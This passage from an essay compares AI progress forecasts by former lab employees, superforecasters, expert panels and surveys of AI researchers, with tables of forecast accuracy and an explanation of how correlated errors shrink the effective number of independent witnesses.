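Here *n* is the number of witnesses and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake. If each estimate has an error variance of σ², the average of *n* estimates has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, and the average of *m* independent estimates has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the formula for the effective number.

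For ten witnesses with ρ = 0.5, the result is 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8.

| Witnesses | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

When former employees tend to make the same errors, asking more of them soon adds little. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the group is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent forecasters, however large it is. When ρ is 0.5, a thousand former employees provide slightly less information than two independent ones.

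Suppose a listener gives a claim a 20% chance, and one former employee's word would double the odds. Ten independent witnesses would multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, raising the chance to 99.6%. If the ten count as only 1.8 independent witnesses, they multiply the odds by about 3.5, raising the chance to 47%. The second calculation is rough, because the formula is for averages of numerical estimates, and nobody has measured ρ for people who leave AI companies.

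The correlation also varies between pairs of people, so a listener should learn more from someone outside the circle, or someone who used to argue the opposite, than from another person who signed the same letter. Karpathy's change of mind about coding agents is useful for this reason. Sceptics share friends and arguments too, so ten of them may also provide much less evidence than ten independent people would.

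### What forecasters expected in 2022

Outside forecasters are a useful comparison because researchers didn't select them for having resigned or raised an alarm. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what later happened in AI.

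| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| AI reached its actual score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI reached its actual score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI reached its actual score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
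| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too cautious, the superforecasters more so than the experts. All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one or two independent surprises than to four. They therefore favour the experts by less than the odds of about 65 to 1 that four independent results would give.

The forecasts about green technology went wrong in the opposite direction. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, but superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

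The experts therefore predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, and were more accurate about AI but less accurate about green technology. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters didn't, or experts may tend to be optimistic about their own fields and AI happened to be the one that moved quickly. Either explanation could also apply to former lab employees, and accurate forecasts in one field aren't enough to tell which is right.

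On the 38 questions that had an answer, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The institute found no significant link between accuracy on these short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. Correctly predicting the Olympiad result therefore shows that a person understood AI's progress in mathematics, but not that they are right about the chance of a catastrophe.

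### The expert panel

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts "fall far short of the warnings from AI lab leaders". Since then, several of the panel's forecasts have turned out too cautious, or nearly so.

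In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

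A note below the institute's article makes the jump look less dramatic. The set contained 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems, two fewer than the new model. The panel was still wrong by about five years on this question, but the error depended on a handful of problems.

In spring 2026 the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

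That survey also produced a much-quoted date for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about half of that, or roughly 40%. On the same assumption, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, or about 20% overall.

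The panel's definition is also strict. AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. It must be on sale, and more than half of the panel must agree that it exists. An AI that automated research inside one lab would not qualify. But the definition explains only part of the disagreement with Kokotajlo's group, which gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

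Since the first survey in 2025, the panel has moved somewhat towards the people who expect rapid change. On a ten-level scale of AI's likely impact by 2040, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. These averages cover only the 264 people who answered both times, so the rise can't come from a change in who took part.

The panel's experts also disagreed widely. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, so if the proof that Levent Alpoge and Claude announced in November 2026 holds up, AI helped to solve one 14 years before the deadline.

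### Surveys of AI researchers

The think tank AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people and, separately, when they will be able to do every job. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the results up to 2023. The Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) gives those from the end of 2024.

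| Survey | Even chance of doing every task | Even chance of doing every job |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates in the two columns were 56 years apart in 2024, though they should be close together, because a machine that can do every task can do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why they differ, but the wording of the questions probably matters. In 2023, some people were asked for the year in which the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50%, and their answers put that point 17 years away. Others were asked for the chance by certain years, and their answers put it 34 years away.

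The date a survey produces depends heavily on how the question was asked, so a former employee's forecast of 2027 may be less extreme than it looks beside a survey date of 2042. The survey's probabilities for earlier dates can also make a warning look less unusual. In 2023 the surveyed researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027. A year later, Saunders told the Senate that he had put the chance of a potentially catastrophic system within about three years at 10% or more. He was describing a different event, but his estimate was hardly bolder than that of the researchers, most of whom had no inside access.

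The researchers were also open to the feedback loop that many former employees predict. Grace and colleagues asked them about the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The typical researcher gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

These surveys have a selection problem of their own. AI Impacts invited almost 20,000 people to take the 2024 survey. About 10% replied, and 1,580 of the responses were usable. Portfolio notes that the surveys probably include too few researchers from frontier labs, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, before any of the progress made in 2025 or 2026.

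A newer but much smaller survey by the website Cybernews asked about recursive self-improvement directly. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, says that 26% of 103 researchers thought in October 2026 that it already existed, 21% expected it within two years and 35% expected it in three to 25 years. Cybernews described it as a process with reduced human involvement but left unclear how much humans may still do, so the researchers may have disagreed about the definition as much as about AI.

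### Who has been further out

On technical tests, outsiders who expected slow progress have probably made larger errors than former employees who expected fast progress. Events moved at 65% to 75% of the pace predicted in AI 2027, which Kokotajlo co-wrote. The expert panel expected AI to take five years to reach a programming score that it reached in weeks. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an Olympiad result that then happened on time.

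Another set of forecasts supports this. At the start of 2025, researchers at the AI Futures Project helped collect predictions for the year from people whose median date for human-level AI was 2030. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reported that these forecasters had been about right on benchmarks, had underestimated AI companies' revenue, and had overestimated how much the public would care about AI. People who volunteer for such an exercise are unusually interested in AI, but they wrote down their predictions in advance.

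Outsiders have sometimes predicted dates that were too early, however. In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to do 18 tasks, and by 2023 researchers had moved 15 of those dates later. Former employees do worse when a forecast depends on how institutions behave, as Hinton's did on hospitals and Aschenbrenner's and Kokotajlo's did on politics.

Insiders also looked better than outsiders at judging how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration there, while company staff had been reporting it for months. But Mother Jones reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published figures showing only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. A former Anthropic employee who said that AI research was going twice as fast might therefore be right about Anthropic but wrong about OpenAI.

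Any running count of errors will be unfair to people who give early dates. On 1 January 2028, everyone will be able to see whether a forecast of AGI by the end of 2027 failed. A forecast of AGI in 2050 could be wrong by 15 years, but nobody will be able to show that by then unless AGI has already arrived. Test results have the opposite bias, because AI has improved fastest at tasks that a computer can mark, and researchers put these tasks in tests. The results may therefore make people who expected slow progress look more wrong about ordinary work than they turn out to be.

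There is almost nothing to compare for the claim that former employees make most often, that AI will soon do AI research by itself. The tournament's AI results were about test scores, and the expert panel's AGI question covers every office job. METR (2025), with the Forecasting Research Institute, did ask about the acceleration of AI progress, but the pilot survey had only eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. They were also predicting what would follow if AI systems reached certain results, so even perfect answers wouldn't have shown who was right about the timing.
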